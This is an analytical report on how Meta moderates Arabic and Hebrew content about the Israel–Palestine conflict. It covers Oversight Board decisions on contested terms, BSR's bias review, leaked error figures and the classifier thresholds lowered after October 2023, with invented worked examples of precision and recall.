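The Board's evidence includes a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after October 7, 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. These counts are less decisive than they look because the researchers could see only what Meta had left up, and Meta was removing the posts most likely to praise a member of Hamas. The study does show that many posts use the word in ordinary mourning, and a careless rule or a weak classifier puts all of them at risk of removal.

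Before accepting the recommendation, Meta tested it by having staff use draft guidance to label real posts from markets where the word is common. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024; PAO stands for "policy advisory opinion") reports that the three remaining signals caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much other speech. Meta agreed to the change on July 2, 2024. It declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language, which the Board had also requested. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Lebanon, had called Meta's response to the Board vague and lacking in transparency.

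In the appendix to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (March 2026), Meta reported that it had changed its instructions to moderators but was still finalising the matching text in its public Community Standards. For more than a year, then, users who consulted those standards could not find the rule that moderators were applying.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) contains the only measure of the change's effect. The Board's data team counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views, and found 19.5% more per day between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024, before the change. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) cites this as the impact of the new policy, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the news. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the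 leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, three weeks later, so people had more reason to use the word in the second period regardless of Meta's rules. The count also includes posts that used the word for anyone, although the ban had applied only to its use for designated people. Tracking another Arabic word for the dead that Meta had never restricted would have helped to separate the two effects.

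### "From the river to the sea"

The slogan "From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinians and their supporters have used it for decades, and Hamas included it in its 2017 charter. Many Jews hear it as a call to destroy Israel and expel or kill its Jewish population. Some people use it to demand equal rights, a single state for both peoples or an end to the occupation.

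The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) covers three Facebook items from November 2023, all in English. The first was a comment with the phrase as a hashtag, alongside "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. The second showed slices of watermelon, a symbol of solidarity with Palestinians, spelling out the phrase above "Palestine will be free". The third was a statement by a Canadian community group that condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers" and expressed solidarity with Palestinian Muslims, Christians and anti-Zionist Jews.

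Meta left all three items up, mostly without human review. Its software automatically closed the reports on the first and third. The watermelon image had about eight million views and 937 people reported it, so some of those reports reached moderators, who found no violation. Software then rejected the appeals in all three cases.

All Board members agreed that the three items should stay up. None contained a threat, attacked Jews or Israelis as people, or mentioned Hamas. The members disagreed about the phrase itself. The majority held that it has no single meaning, that it is older than Hamas, and that a terrorist group's use of it does not make it inherently violent. They therefore wanted Meta to act on other elements of a post, such as "go back to Poland" or a picture of a paraglider, which recalls how some attackers entered Israel on October 7. They also opposed using the phrase as a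 signal to send a post for review.

A minority thought that October 7 had changed what the phrase conveys, and wanted Meta to presume that it glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly shows otherwise. This rule would be milder than it sounds if people applied it as these members did, since they accepted the watermelon image as clearly innocent although it contained only the phrase, four more words and some fruit. In practice, the two sides differ over posts with almost no context. But a classifier trained to presume glorification might remove posts like the watermelon image, so the majority's resistance to any default makes more sense for automated moderation. The majority's objection to human review is harder to defend, since a reviewer who reads the whole post can leave it up.

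When Meta considered blocking hashtags that contained the phrase, its staff reviewed the posts under them and found only a handful of violations, none of them because of the phrase. In May 2021, by contrast, #AlAqsa had been put on a blocklist because it resembled the name of an armed group. Research for the Board also found no post that called for the death of Jews or supported the October 7 attack, but as with "shaheed", the researchers could not see what Meta had removed.

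They found that uses of the phrase on Facebook became overwhelmingly English after October 7. In the six months before, they counted 1,600 uses in Arabic and 1,400 in English. From then until March 23, 2024, they counted 2,880 in Arabic and 82,082 in English. A wrong rule about this slogan would therefore mainly affect English posts, unlike a wrong rule about "shaheed", which mainly affects Arabic ones.

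The Board could not say how much antisemitic or anti-Muslim content was on the platforms, and it urged Meta to start measuring attacks by the characteristic they target, as BSR had recommended. In December 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would take no further action, citing limited resources and other priorities. Meta has therefore published no figures showing whether antisemitic posts rose or fell after it left the slogan up.

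### "Zionist"

Meta's hateful conduct rules protect people from attacks based on their religion or nationality, but not their politics. "Zionist" means a supporter of a political movement, but some people also use it to mean "Jew" or "Israeli". Before July 2024, Meta treated it as meaning "Jew" or "Israeli" only when a post compared Zionists to rats or when the context made that meaning plain, as in a post that mentioned Jews celebrating Passover and then declared hatred for "those Zionists".

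Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) announced a broader rule after consultations with 145 academics and representatives of civil society. Meta would now remove attacks on Zionists that:

- claimed they run the world or control the media;
- compared them to pigs, filth or vermin;
- called for physical harm to them;
- denied their existence;
- mocked them for having a disease.

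Posts explicitly about the political movement were still allowed.

Critics had complained that the old rule protected too little. The Combat Antisemitism Movement (2024), in a statement with 35 signatories, said the new rule would help close an "antisemitism loophole" and urged other platforms to copy it. The American Jewish Committee (2024), which had taken part in Meta's consultation, argued that "Zionist" often serves as code for Jews and that the vast majority of Jews identify as Zionists. 7amleh's *Digital Rights Advocates Share Concern over Meta’s Updated Hate Speech Policy* (2024), co-signed by Jewish Voice for Peace and other groups, objected that the change would encourage people to confuse a political ideology with Jewish or Israeli identity. SMEX had also urged Meta not to treat the word as a substitute.

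The case for the rule is strongest for claims about controlling the media, which repeat an old story about Jews and make little sense as criticism of a movement that set out to found a state. The case is weaker for animal insults. Someone who writes "Zionist pigs" under a video of settlers burning an olive grove may well mean the settlers and their politics, and Meta's hateful conduct rules let users call the supporters of other political movements pigs. Most Jews are Zionists, which explains why many of them feel targeted by such a post but doesn't establish what the writer meant.

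Meta left open how to treat "Zionists are war criminals". Its rules forbade comparing a nationality to criminals, yet people often say "the Americans" when they mean the American army. According to Meta's *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), the company sent the Oversight Board three related cases, including a post that read "Genocide….. all Israelis are criminals". The Board advised Meta to allow accusations against groups that represent a state, such as soldiers or police, and to consider the type of crime, because atrocities are more typical of states than of private people. By that reasoning, "Zionists are war criminals" would probably stay up, and "Zionists are thieves" would be less likely to.

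### Hebrew expressions

The reasoning in these rulings can be applied to several Hebrew expressions, although none of the rulings tested one. The simplest case is *mavet la'aravim*, "death to Arabs", a chant heard at Israeli nationalist marches and football matches. It calls for the death of an ethnic group, so it breaks Meta's rules unless the writer is reporting or condemning it. The Board has asked Meta to allow "death to" as a figure of speech in some posts about political leaders. That recommendation, which Meta was still considering in early 2026, does not extend to ethnic groups.

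"Erase Gaza" is harder to judge than "from the river to the sea". It contains a verb of destruction, which the other slogan does not, but its object is a place, and the writer could mean the people, the buildings or the Hamas government. Meta makes an exception for hopes that terrorists will die, so a writer who meant Hamas would have a defence, but moderators could not confirm or reject it from the words alone. To be consistent, a platform would also have to treat "erase Israel" in Arabic the same way, including when the writer claims to mean only the state.

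"From the river to the sea" has a close Hebrew counterpart. The 1977 platform of Likud, now Israel's ruling party, declared that "between the Sea and the Jordan there will only be Israeli sovereignty". The majority's approach would allow both phrases. The minority's would treat them differently, because its presumption depends on a designated organisation having adopted the phrase, and Likud is a legal party. Members of the minority could answer that the risk is different because Hamas had just carried out a massacre. That answer will not fully satisfy Palestinians who hear the Likud line as a plan to rule or expel them.

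Hebrew may also have counterparts to "Zionist". Amalek, the biblical people whom the Israelites were commanded to wipe out, can stand for Hamas or for Palestinians in general. Meta says it treats a substitute term as if it named the protected group when people commonly understand it that way. If its staff studied "Amalek" as they studied "Zionist", they might well adopt a similar rule and remove "wipe out Amalek" when "Amalek" meant Palestinians.

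Hebrew speakers also use the word "shaheed", usually to refer to a Palestinian attacker and without implying approval. Meta's old ban covered borrowed forms of the word in other languages, so an Israeli who cursed a dead bomber as a "shahid" had technically broken a rule against praising him.

### How three kinds of moderation would handle these expressions

The posts in the table are invented. The keyword rule removes every post that contains "shaheed". The classifier was trained on removals Meta made before 2024. The reviewer reads the whole post and applies the newer rule. "M." is a man on Meta's list.

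| Post | Keyword rule | Classifier trained on old removals | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My sister is a shaheed. She was six." | Removes | May remove | Leaves up |
| "No streetlights on Shaheed M. Street again" | Removes | Probably removes | Leaves up |
| "Shaheed M., we will carry your rifle" | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| "He showed us the way", over a portrait of M. | Misses | May miss | Removes |
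| "Erase Gaza", in Hebrew | Misses | Depends on how reviewers labelled similar posts | Has to decide who is meant |

Suppose the classifier was trained on 1,000 posts containing "shaheed", and 800 of them broke the old rule by using the word for a designated person. If the classifier cannot distinguish designated people from others, it will give every post containing the word a score near 0.8. If the platform lowered its removal threshold below that score in a crisis, it would remove all of these posts, including the one about the six-year-old.

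Now suppose the platform adopts the new rule, under which only 200 of the 1,000 posts are violations. The score should fall to 0.2, but the model will keep producing 0.8 until people relabel the old examples or add enough new ones. The reform therefore requires updating the training examples as well as the instructions to moderators. Meta says it sends reviewers the kinds of posts its models handle badly, which should speed up the correction. It has not made public how long this took for "shaheed".

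Reviewers who read the context avoid most of these errors, but they need to know who M. was, recognise his face and understand the dialect. Meta doubted that moderators working at speed could tell whether a post with the word and a picture of an armed man was neutral discussion. Some disagreements would remain however much context reviewers read. A platform that leaves up 100 posts saying only "from the river to the sea" has made no mistakes by the standard of the Board's majority, but 100 by the minority's.

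## What did Meta's internal documents and its commissioned review find?

The most quoted figure about mistakes in Arabic moderation, 77%, comes from an internal Facebook document from 2020. It was among thousands of pages that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress. A consortium of news organisations obtained those copies and published stories about them in October 2021, a few days before Facebook renamed itself Meta. BSR's review, which Meta published in September 2022, compared the moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content.

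### The "77 percent" figure

News organisations disagreed about whether people or algorithms had made the mistakes. According to an Associated Press story, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), outsourced moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Most of them were Moroccans who struggled with the dialects of other countries. A shorter version, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), also attributes the figure to moderators. The magazine WIRED, working from the same leak, attributed the errors to algorithms, and Facebook told WIRED that the figure was wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, has since repeated the version about algorithms without mentioning that Facebook disputed the figure.

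The remedy depends on whether moderators or the classifier caused the errors. If moderators misread dialects, Facebook needed to hire other moderators or assign them different posts, whereas a faulty classifier needed retraining. Both accounts could be partly right, since moderators' decisions become training data.

The 77% is the share of posts flagged as terrorist content that were flagged wrongly. It is not the false positive rate, which is the share of permitted posts that were flagged. A false positive rate of 77% would mean that Facebook was flagging about three quarters of all permitted posts in Arabic, its third most common language. If Arabic speakers published a million permitted posts and the system flagged 1,000 posts, 770 of them wrongly, its precision would be 23%, because only 230 flags were right. Its false positive rate would be 770 divided by a million, or less than 0.1%.

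The Associated Press's wording allows another reading, in which moderators flagged 77% of the inoffensive posts that reached them. That would be a false positive rate, but only for posts in the review queue. If a queue held 500 inoffensive posts and 500 real violations, and moderators flagged 385 of the inoffensive posts and all of the violations, their precision would be 56%. The news stories don't give the details needed to choose between these readings: how many posts Facebook checked, how it selected them and who decided that they were inoffensive. A sample drawn from users' complaints, for example, would produce a much higher figure than a random one.

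Other leaked documents make it plausible that the problem was large, whatever the exact number. In one case, reviewers wrongly flagged a set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90% of the time. The Casablanca office had told Facebook in a survey that it could handle "every dialect" of Arabic, but according to an internal document, this was false. Reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect was "close to non-existent", although Iraq had the highest reported volume of hate speech in the region. One author complained that Facebook's enforcement of its counterterrorism rules in Arabic was keeping users out of political debate.

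Facebook also recorded that it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. This doesn't fit easily with the 77% figure. If 77% of removals had been mistaken, and users whose posts were wrongly removed were at least as likely to appeal as other users, accurate reviewers would have reversed at least 77% of the appealed removals. The higher figure may have covered only terrorism flags, some of which never led to a removal, or reviewers may have missed some of the mistakes.

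Some users changed how they wrote to avoid removal. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza who had to rebuild his Facebook page 17 times, avoided the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. Others wrote in an old form of Arabic script without dots, which got past Instagram's hate speech filters. Error rates don't count the posts that people reword or decide not to publish, because those posts are never mistakenly removed.

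The leak also supports the complaint that Facebook removed too little. POLITICO asked ISD, a group that researches extremism, to help review some of the documents. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* concluded that Facebook had too few Arabic-speaking staff and that its software was failing to detect violent hate speech and terrorist content. Together, the documents suggest that Facebook's Arabic moderation had low precision and low recall.

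Facebook told the Associated Press that it had spent two years recruiting staff who knew local dialects, but conceded that on Arabic, "We still have more work to do". The AP reported no comparable figures for Hebrew, so even if the 77% figure is accurate, it does not show that Arabic speakers fared worse than Hebrew speakers. The documents also predate the fighting of May 2021.

### The request for an independent review

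In its September 2021 decision *Shared Al Jazeera post*, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook engage a body associated with neither side of the conflict to determine whether its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including its use of automation, was free of bias. The Board wanted the review to cover incitement against any target as well as the treatment of Palestinian posts, and to include users outside Israel and the Palestinian territories. The case concerned a Facebook user who had shared a news report about a threat by the Izz al-Din al-Qassam Brigades, the military wing of Hamas. Facebook removed the post and later restored it, and the Board agreed that the removal had been unjustified.

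Meta (2022) said in its response to BSR's report that it had started planning a review before the Board's decision. It chose a "rapid" review instead of a full human rights impact assessment so that work could begin quickly. BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company should identify whose rights it has harmed and address the harm. The Board had asked whether there was bias, which is partly a statistical question, but this kind of review is designed mainly to produce recommendations.

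BSR had far better access than any outside researcher. It interviewed Meta staff and people affected by Meta's decisions in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. Meta also gave it data on Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases from Israel or Palestine, and on enforcement by software and by human reviewers. BSR also examined individual removals and account restrictions, so it could compare what people told it with Meta's records.

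### What BSR found in each language

Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, according to the data BSR saw. Proactive detection, in which software finds a possible violation before anyone reports it, was also "significantly higher" for Arabic. BSR said this difference arose largely because Meta's policies incorporated legal obligations about foreign terrorist organisations and because Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew.

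In Hebrew, the main problem was under-enforcement. Meta had no Hebrew hostile speech classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. The number of cases then rose, by as much as ten times on peak days, and staff told BSR that there were too few reviewers in either language. Meta had made Jerusalem a temporary high-risk location on April 23 and extended that status to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza on May 13. This status brought stricter rules on weapons and veiled threats for everyone in those places, but Meta had a hostile speech classifier to look for violations only in Arabic.

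That difference alone could produce both of BSR's main findings. In this invented example, Arabic and Hebrew speakers post, break the rules and report each other's posts equally often, and reviewers are equally good in both languages.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that break the rules | 200 | 200 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed after user reports | 45 | 45 |
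| Permitted posts removed after user reports | 5 | 5 |
| Further rule-breaking posts removed by a classifier | 100 | 0 |
| Further permitted posts removed by a classifier | 60 | 0 |
| Recall | 72.5% | 22.5% |
| False positive rate | 0.66% | 0.05% |

The platform removes 65 permitted posts in Arabic and 5 in Hebrew, and leaves up 55 violations in Arabic and 155 in Hebrew. Palestinians could reasonably complain of censorship and also that threats against them in Hebrew went unnoticed. If the platform introduced an equally good Hebrew classifier, the figures for the two languages would match, but only because it would remove more permitted Hebrew posts, and it would still remove 65 permitted Arabic posts.

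BSR also found that Meta had mistakenly removed Israelis' posts and restricted their accounts. Meta had missed Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis, and posts that praised Hamas, including some by Palestinian political authorities. BSR concluded that hate speech and incitement against Palestinians, Arab Israelis, Jewish Israelis and Jewish communities abroad had all appeared on Meta's platforms.

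Organisations that monitor antisemitism had recorded posts that clearly broke Meta's rules but stayed up. BSR could not independently verify their data. Meta could not say whether antisemitic content had increased, because it recorded the severity of hate speech but not its target. The company also lacked staff who knew some of the smaller European languages in which such posts appeared. A comparison limited to Arabic and Hebrew would therefore overlook part of the reason Meta missed antisemitic posts.

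People outside the company told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to incite violence and coordinate attacks on Arab Israelis, Jewish Israelis and journalists. When WhatsApp acted against groups belonging to terrorist organisations, it also disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics. It restored the accounts after learning of the mistake.

BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. It gave particular weight to the timing. Losing an account for a week is worse for a journalist during an airstrike campaign than in a quiet month, and it limits what others can learn about events. For people whom users threatened or attacked, the relevant harms were to their physical safety and their right to be free from incitement.

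### The #AlAqsa blocklist

The clearest individual error in the review is that Meta's systems hid #AlAqsa from search results. Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque during prayers on May 7, 2021. Meta learned on May 11 that the hashtag was being hidden and published an explanation the next day. According to the Associated Press, the company blamed its algorithms for confusing the mosque with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed offshoot of the Palestinian party Fatah.

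BSR traced the error to a contractor's worker who had put the hashtag on the blocklist. The software followed the list, and no classifier had misjudged a post, though many people remember the case as a failure of artificial intelligence. BSR blamed a lack of oversight that let one worker hide a phrase huge numbers of people were using.

The case also shows a gap in how platforms count errors. A user could still publish a post with the hashtag, and Meta might never have taken action against it, so a study that sampled removed posts would have missed one of the most damaging errors of the crisis.

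Meta changed the process before it published BSR's report. Contractors can now only propose keywords, and teams of in-house experts decide whether to add them. Meta (2023) reported that it knew of no comparable error since the change. Few other problems in the review have a single identifiable cause and a remedy that clearly matches it.

### Intentional and unintentional bias

The Board had asked about bias without defining it, so BSR defined it. It called bias intentional if a company deliberately treats some people differently, and unintentional if policies or processes affect some people differently even though they appear neutral or exist for legal reasons. BSR also separated bias in Meta's policies from bias in the systems that apply them.

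BSR found no intentional bias, either in the company as a whole or among individual employees. It saw no sign that Meta had written or applied its rules to help or harm a religious, ethnic or national group, and it noted that Meta's staff had a range of backgrounds and views on the conflict. This does not prove that nobody was biased, because a prejudiced employee would be unlikely to admit it in an interview. But BSR also examined company data and individual cases, and its review does not support the allegation that Meta had a deliberate policy against Palestinians.

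BSR's review found several instances of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. The main one in Meta's policies was the rule on dangerous organisations. BSR pointed to the makeup of governments' terrorism lists and to the lack of an exception for praising a designated group's work in government. An Israeli could praise a town council for repairing the water supply, while a resident of Gaza who praised the Hamas authorities for the same thing broke the rule. The rule's heavier penalties added to the burden on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

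Civil society organisations told BSR that Meta had left some violent Israeli extremist groups off its list. BSR warned that omitting known Israeli groups might be discriminatory, though it did not think the list needed equal numbers of Israelis and Palestinians.

Within the moderation system, BSR pointed to Meta's lack of a Hebrew classifier, to Arabic posts that may have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect, and to Arabic classifiers that were probably less accurate for Palestinian speech. It presented the last two as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

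American discrimination law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is deliberate, and disparate impact, which need not be. An employer whose hiring test has a disparate impact can defend it by showing that the job requires it. BSR's definition of unintentional bias includes no such defense, so even a rule that Meta must follow by law would count as biased if it affected Palestinians more. The finding therefore shows that Palestinians were burdened more, but not how much of that burden Meta could justify.

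In its response to BSR's report and in each later update, Meta notes that publishing the document is not an admission of, or agreement with, any of BSR's findings or methods.

### What the review could not measure

BSR published no error rates because it judged that Meta's data lacked the quality and confidence needed for detailed disclosure. It used the data to check what it had learned from interviews and documents. BSR reported that over-enforcement was "greater" in Arabic, but not how much greater, how many mistakes there were, or how sure it was that the difference was real.

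The per-user comparison also fails to account for how often people post, because it adjusts only for the size of the two populations. Wrongful removals per user equal permitted posts per user multiplied by the false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted three times as often as Hebrew speakers during the crisis, they would lose three times as many permitted posts per user, even with the same false positive rate.

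BSR had no base rates or ground truth for the two languages, so it used "over-enforcement" and "under-enforcement" to mean only that it had found instances of each. Base rates matter because a group that breaks the rules more often may also post more borderline material, which reviewers and classifiers are more likely to misjudge. BSR acknowledged that it had not accounted for any such differences.

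The report ends with a disclaimer that it is not an audit or certification and that its conclusions depend on the information BSR received. A company that pays for a review and supplies the data has some influence over the result, even if it never interferes. But the main conclusions were unfavourable to Meta. Several, such as the missing Hebrew classifier and the blocklist error, are also facts about Meta's systems that don't depend on an error rate.

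### The 21 recommendations

In September 2022, Meta promised to implement ten of BSR's 21 recommendations, implement four in part and study the feasibility of six. It rejected the remaining one, which was to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Its later updates counted progress as follows:

| Update | Complete | In progress | No further updates or action |
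|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| September 2024 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

The rise from 10 to 16 overstates what Meta did in the final period, when only two recommendations were newly complete. Meta considered the other four finished by September 2022 and had previously put them in the last column. It describes all 16 as "fully implemented", although its own definition of "complete" includes partial implementation of what it had promised. The recommendation still in progress is to publish figures on government requests.

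Several recommendations asked Meta only to review or assess something, so it could complete them without making the change that critics wanted. BSR suggested that Meta review whether its rule on dangerous organisations should stop covering praise and cover only support and representation. Meta consulted more than 100 experts for the review and kept a narrower ban on praise under the name "glorification". According to Meta (2024), other changes to the rule gave users more room to discuss elections, peace agreements and human rights, and unclear references to designated events or ideologies in the strictest tier no longer brought a strike.

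The Hebrew classifier, among the first results, had launched by September 2022. Meta warned that accuracy is harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training requires large amounts of text. It marked the recommendation complete a year later, shortly before the October 7 attack, without publishing the classifier's precision or recall.

BSR had asked Meta to assess whether a dialect-specific classifier for Arabic was feasible and desirable, which most naturally means a model trained to find violations in a dialect such as Palestinian Arabic. Meta started experimenting, and by September 2023 had decided to add software that identifies a post's dialect. It counted the recommendation as complete. Such software can help route a post to a suitable reviewer, but it does not determine whether the post breaks a rule. If a classifier wrongly flags a Palestinian idiom and the post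 is removed automatically, identifying the dialect helps only if Meta uses that information before the removal or on appeal.

Routing by dialect took longer. After examining two years of data, Meta concluded in 2023 that it would make moderation of the most severe Arabic content more precise, but would require "a fundamental change in our systems". A system that detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it went live in November 2024, more than a year into the war in Gaza, although Meta reported that it had already improved the routing of Arabic posts after October 7. The new system addresses the problem in the leaked documents, where reviewers in Casablanca were judging Egyptian posts. Meta expects it to reduce errors, but has not published a comparison of error rates before and after the launch.

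Meta made less progress on counting hate speech by its target. In 2022 it objected that such detailed measurement was difficult and that subjective assessments risked profiling people. In 2024 it reported testing a method called Race Data Measurement, intended to show whether users of different races and ethnicities had different experiences of its products. The results would reveal little about how many posts attack Jews, Muslims or Arabs. Meta dropped the work in 2025.

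Meta also dropped a plan to tell users more precisely how their posts had broken parts of its rule on dangerous organisations, giving priority to other work. It had added more specific messages for 43 kinds of violation in 2022. However, Facebook made its penalties milder in February 2023. It now starts blocking people from posting at the seventh strike instead of the second, which limits the damage from a few mistaken removals.

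Palestinian and international organisations became less patient as the updates continued. In September 2023, 7amleh (2023) welcomed the planned overhaul of the rule on dangerous organisations but urged Meta to implement every recommendation immediately. In October 2024, *Israel and Palestine* (2024), an open letter published by ARTICLE 19, expressed disappointment at "insufficient action" and described a continuing failure to respect human rights. Meta's changes to blocklists and routing address causes that BSR had identified, so they answer part of that criticism.

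BSR asked Meta to assess how accurately its software and reviewers applied the rule on dangerous organisations in Arabic, and to act on the results. That assessment could have settled the argument over the 77%. Meta replied in 2022 that it already had "a robust accuracy program" covering the Arabic market, and it counts this recommendation among the 16 it has implemented. BSR had not asked Meta to publish the results, and Meta's updates contain no accuracy figure for Arabic.

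## How have Meta's settings for the two languages changed since October 2023?

A month after Meta marked its work on a Hebrew classifier as complete, Hamas attacked Israel, and Meta made its automatic filters in the region much more aggressive. Meta says it later reversed the measures it took at the start of the war. In January 2025, it also stopped searching for many kinds of violation and began relying on users to report them. Meta made these changes by place or type of violation, not by language, so their effects on Arabic and Hebrew depended on which classifiers it was running and which rules people were breaking.

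### From 80% to 25%

Instagram normally hid a comment if a classifier was at least 80% confident that it was hostile. After the October 7 attack, comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold and violent content increased, so Meta lowered the threshold to 40%. Managers were satisfied with the results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but hostile comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, and Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the change two weeks after the attack in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023). The Israeli news site Ynetnews summarised the figures in *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*.

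A Meta spokesperson told the *Journal* that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, and that the company needed the lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. Meta had publicly pledged to apply its policies equally around the world, and members of an internal forum for Muslim employees objected. "What we’re saying and what we’re doing seem completely opposed at the moment," one wrote. Meta's teams in Tel Aviv and Dubai also disagreed about how to enforce the rules.

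The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes leaked documents that appear to concern the same change. An engineer had warned that it might be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had taken the measure and called it a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories.

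Users told 7amleh that Instagram had moved their comments to the bottom of the list, where readers had to click to see them. Many of these comments contained a Palestinian flag. In The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis*, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company hid the flag in some "offensive" contexts, and pointed to its bans on supporting Hamas and on mocking anyone's death. Three flags under a photograph of a murdered Israeli could well be mockery. But The Intercept also found a hidden comment made up of hearts and flags under a video of a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Jordan, and others that contained only hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Nobody outside Meta knows what scores these comments received. A classifier might score a short comment at 30% if its meaning depends on the picture above it, and a threshold of 25% would hide it.

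### What happens to 1,000 comments

An invented example shows the effect of the three thresholds. Suppose people post 1,000 comments, 100 of which break the rules, and the classifier's scores are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the comments it scores at 30% break the rules.

| Score | Comments | Break the rules | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 40% to 79% | 50 | 29 | 21 |
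| 25% to 39% | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Below 25% | 850 | 17 | 833 |

Each threshold hides every comment at or above it:

| Threshold | Comments hidden | Permitted comments hidden | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 4 | 90% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 90 | 25 | 72% | 65% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 150 | 67 | 55% | 83% | 7.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% reduces the number of hostile comments that readers see from 64 in 100 to 17, which matters to a family whose relative has just been killed or kidnapped. But the platform also hides 67 permitted comments instead of 4. The final step, from 40% to 25%, is the least efficient, catching 18 more violations and hiding 42 more permitted comments. A comment that scores just above 25% is about three times as likely to be permitted as to break the rules.

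A threshold also implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a comment breaks the rules, *m* the harm of missing a violation and *w* the harm of wrongly hiding a permitted comment. Hiding the comment does less harm on average than leaving it up if *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, so the best threshold is *p* = *w* ÷ (*m* + *w*). A threshold of 80% makes sense if wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a violation, and one of 25% makes sense if missing a violation is three times as bad.

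The second judgement is defensible in the weeks after a massacre, especially since readers can still click on a hidden comment. Making the weights depend on where the writer lives is harder to explain. At 40%, missing a violation counts as one and a half times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment, and at 25% it counts as three times as bad. Relative to a missed violation, Meta was in effect giving a wrongly hidden comment from Ramallah half the weight of one from Beirut.

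### Whether more violations justify a lower threshold

Meta's explanation was that Palestinian comments had a higher base rate of violations. If the scores are well calibrated, they already account for this. A comment scored at 30% has a 30% chance of breaking the rules wherever it comes from, so a higher base rate is no reason to treat it differently. The explanation makes more sense if Meta was trying to leave a similar number of hostile comments visible in each place.

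Suppose that a second place also produces 1,000 comments but has twice as many in each of the top three rows of the first table, and 200 violations in all. With the threshold at 40%, 70 violations stay visible there, compared with 35 in the first place. Lowering the second place's threshold to 25% cuts its number to 34, so readers see about as much abuse from either place. But the platform then hides 134 of the second place's 800 permitted comments, or 17%, which is six times the first place's rate of 2.8%. If both places had kept the 40% threshold, the platform would have hidden 6% of the second place's permitted comments.

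Meta could rightly say that it was giving the targets of abuse equal protection, and its Muslim employees could rightly say that it was treating people who wrote permitted comments unequally. A pledge to apply policies equally does not settle whether the protection of targets or the treatment of those commenters should be equal.

The case for the lower threshold also depends on how well the classifier's scores are calibrated for Palestinian Arabic. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools had struggled with the dialect. If only 10% of the dialect's comments that scored 25–39% broke the rules, the last reduction would have hidden nine permitted comments for every violation. Meta has not published the evidence that Palestinians' comments broke its rules more often. If it relied on the classifier's own flags, and the classifier misread the dialect, those errors would have created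 part of the difference. The claim is much stronger if people who understood the dialect checked a random sample.

Another of Meta's measures limits abuse from strangers without requiring software to judge what a comment means. According to Ynetnews, Meta changed the default settings in the region so that only friends and followers could comment on people's posts, because Hamas supporters had been leaving taunts about Israelis who had been killed or kidnapped.

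### The Hebrew classifier that Instagram did not use on comments

In October 2023 Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments. The classifier "didn’t have enough data" to work adequately, according to the *Journal*'s report, which The Intercept quotes. A few weeks earlier, Meta had told the public that the classifier "proactively detects and actions" hostile speech in Hebrew. Both statements could be true, because Meta may have been using the classifier on Facebook or on Instagram posts, but the public statement gave no sign that Instagram comments were an exception.

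This gap suggests that the new thresholds, which Meta set by location, worked mostly on Arabic, because a threshold can only apply to a comment that has a score. If an Arab citizen of Israel and a Jewish neighbour wrote equally hostile replies under the same photograph, one in Arabic and one in Hebrew, the 40% threshold formally covered both. But it could hide only the Arabic reply, unless some other filter scored the Hebrew one. This is an inference from the two reports, and users could still report the Hebrew comment.

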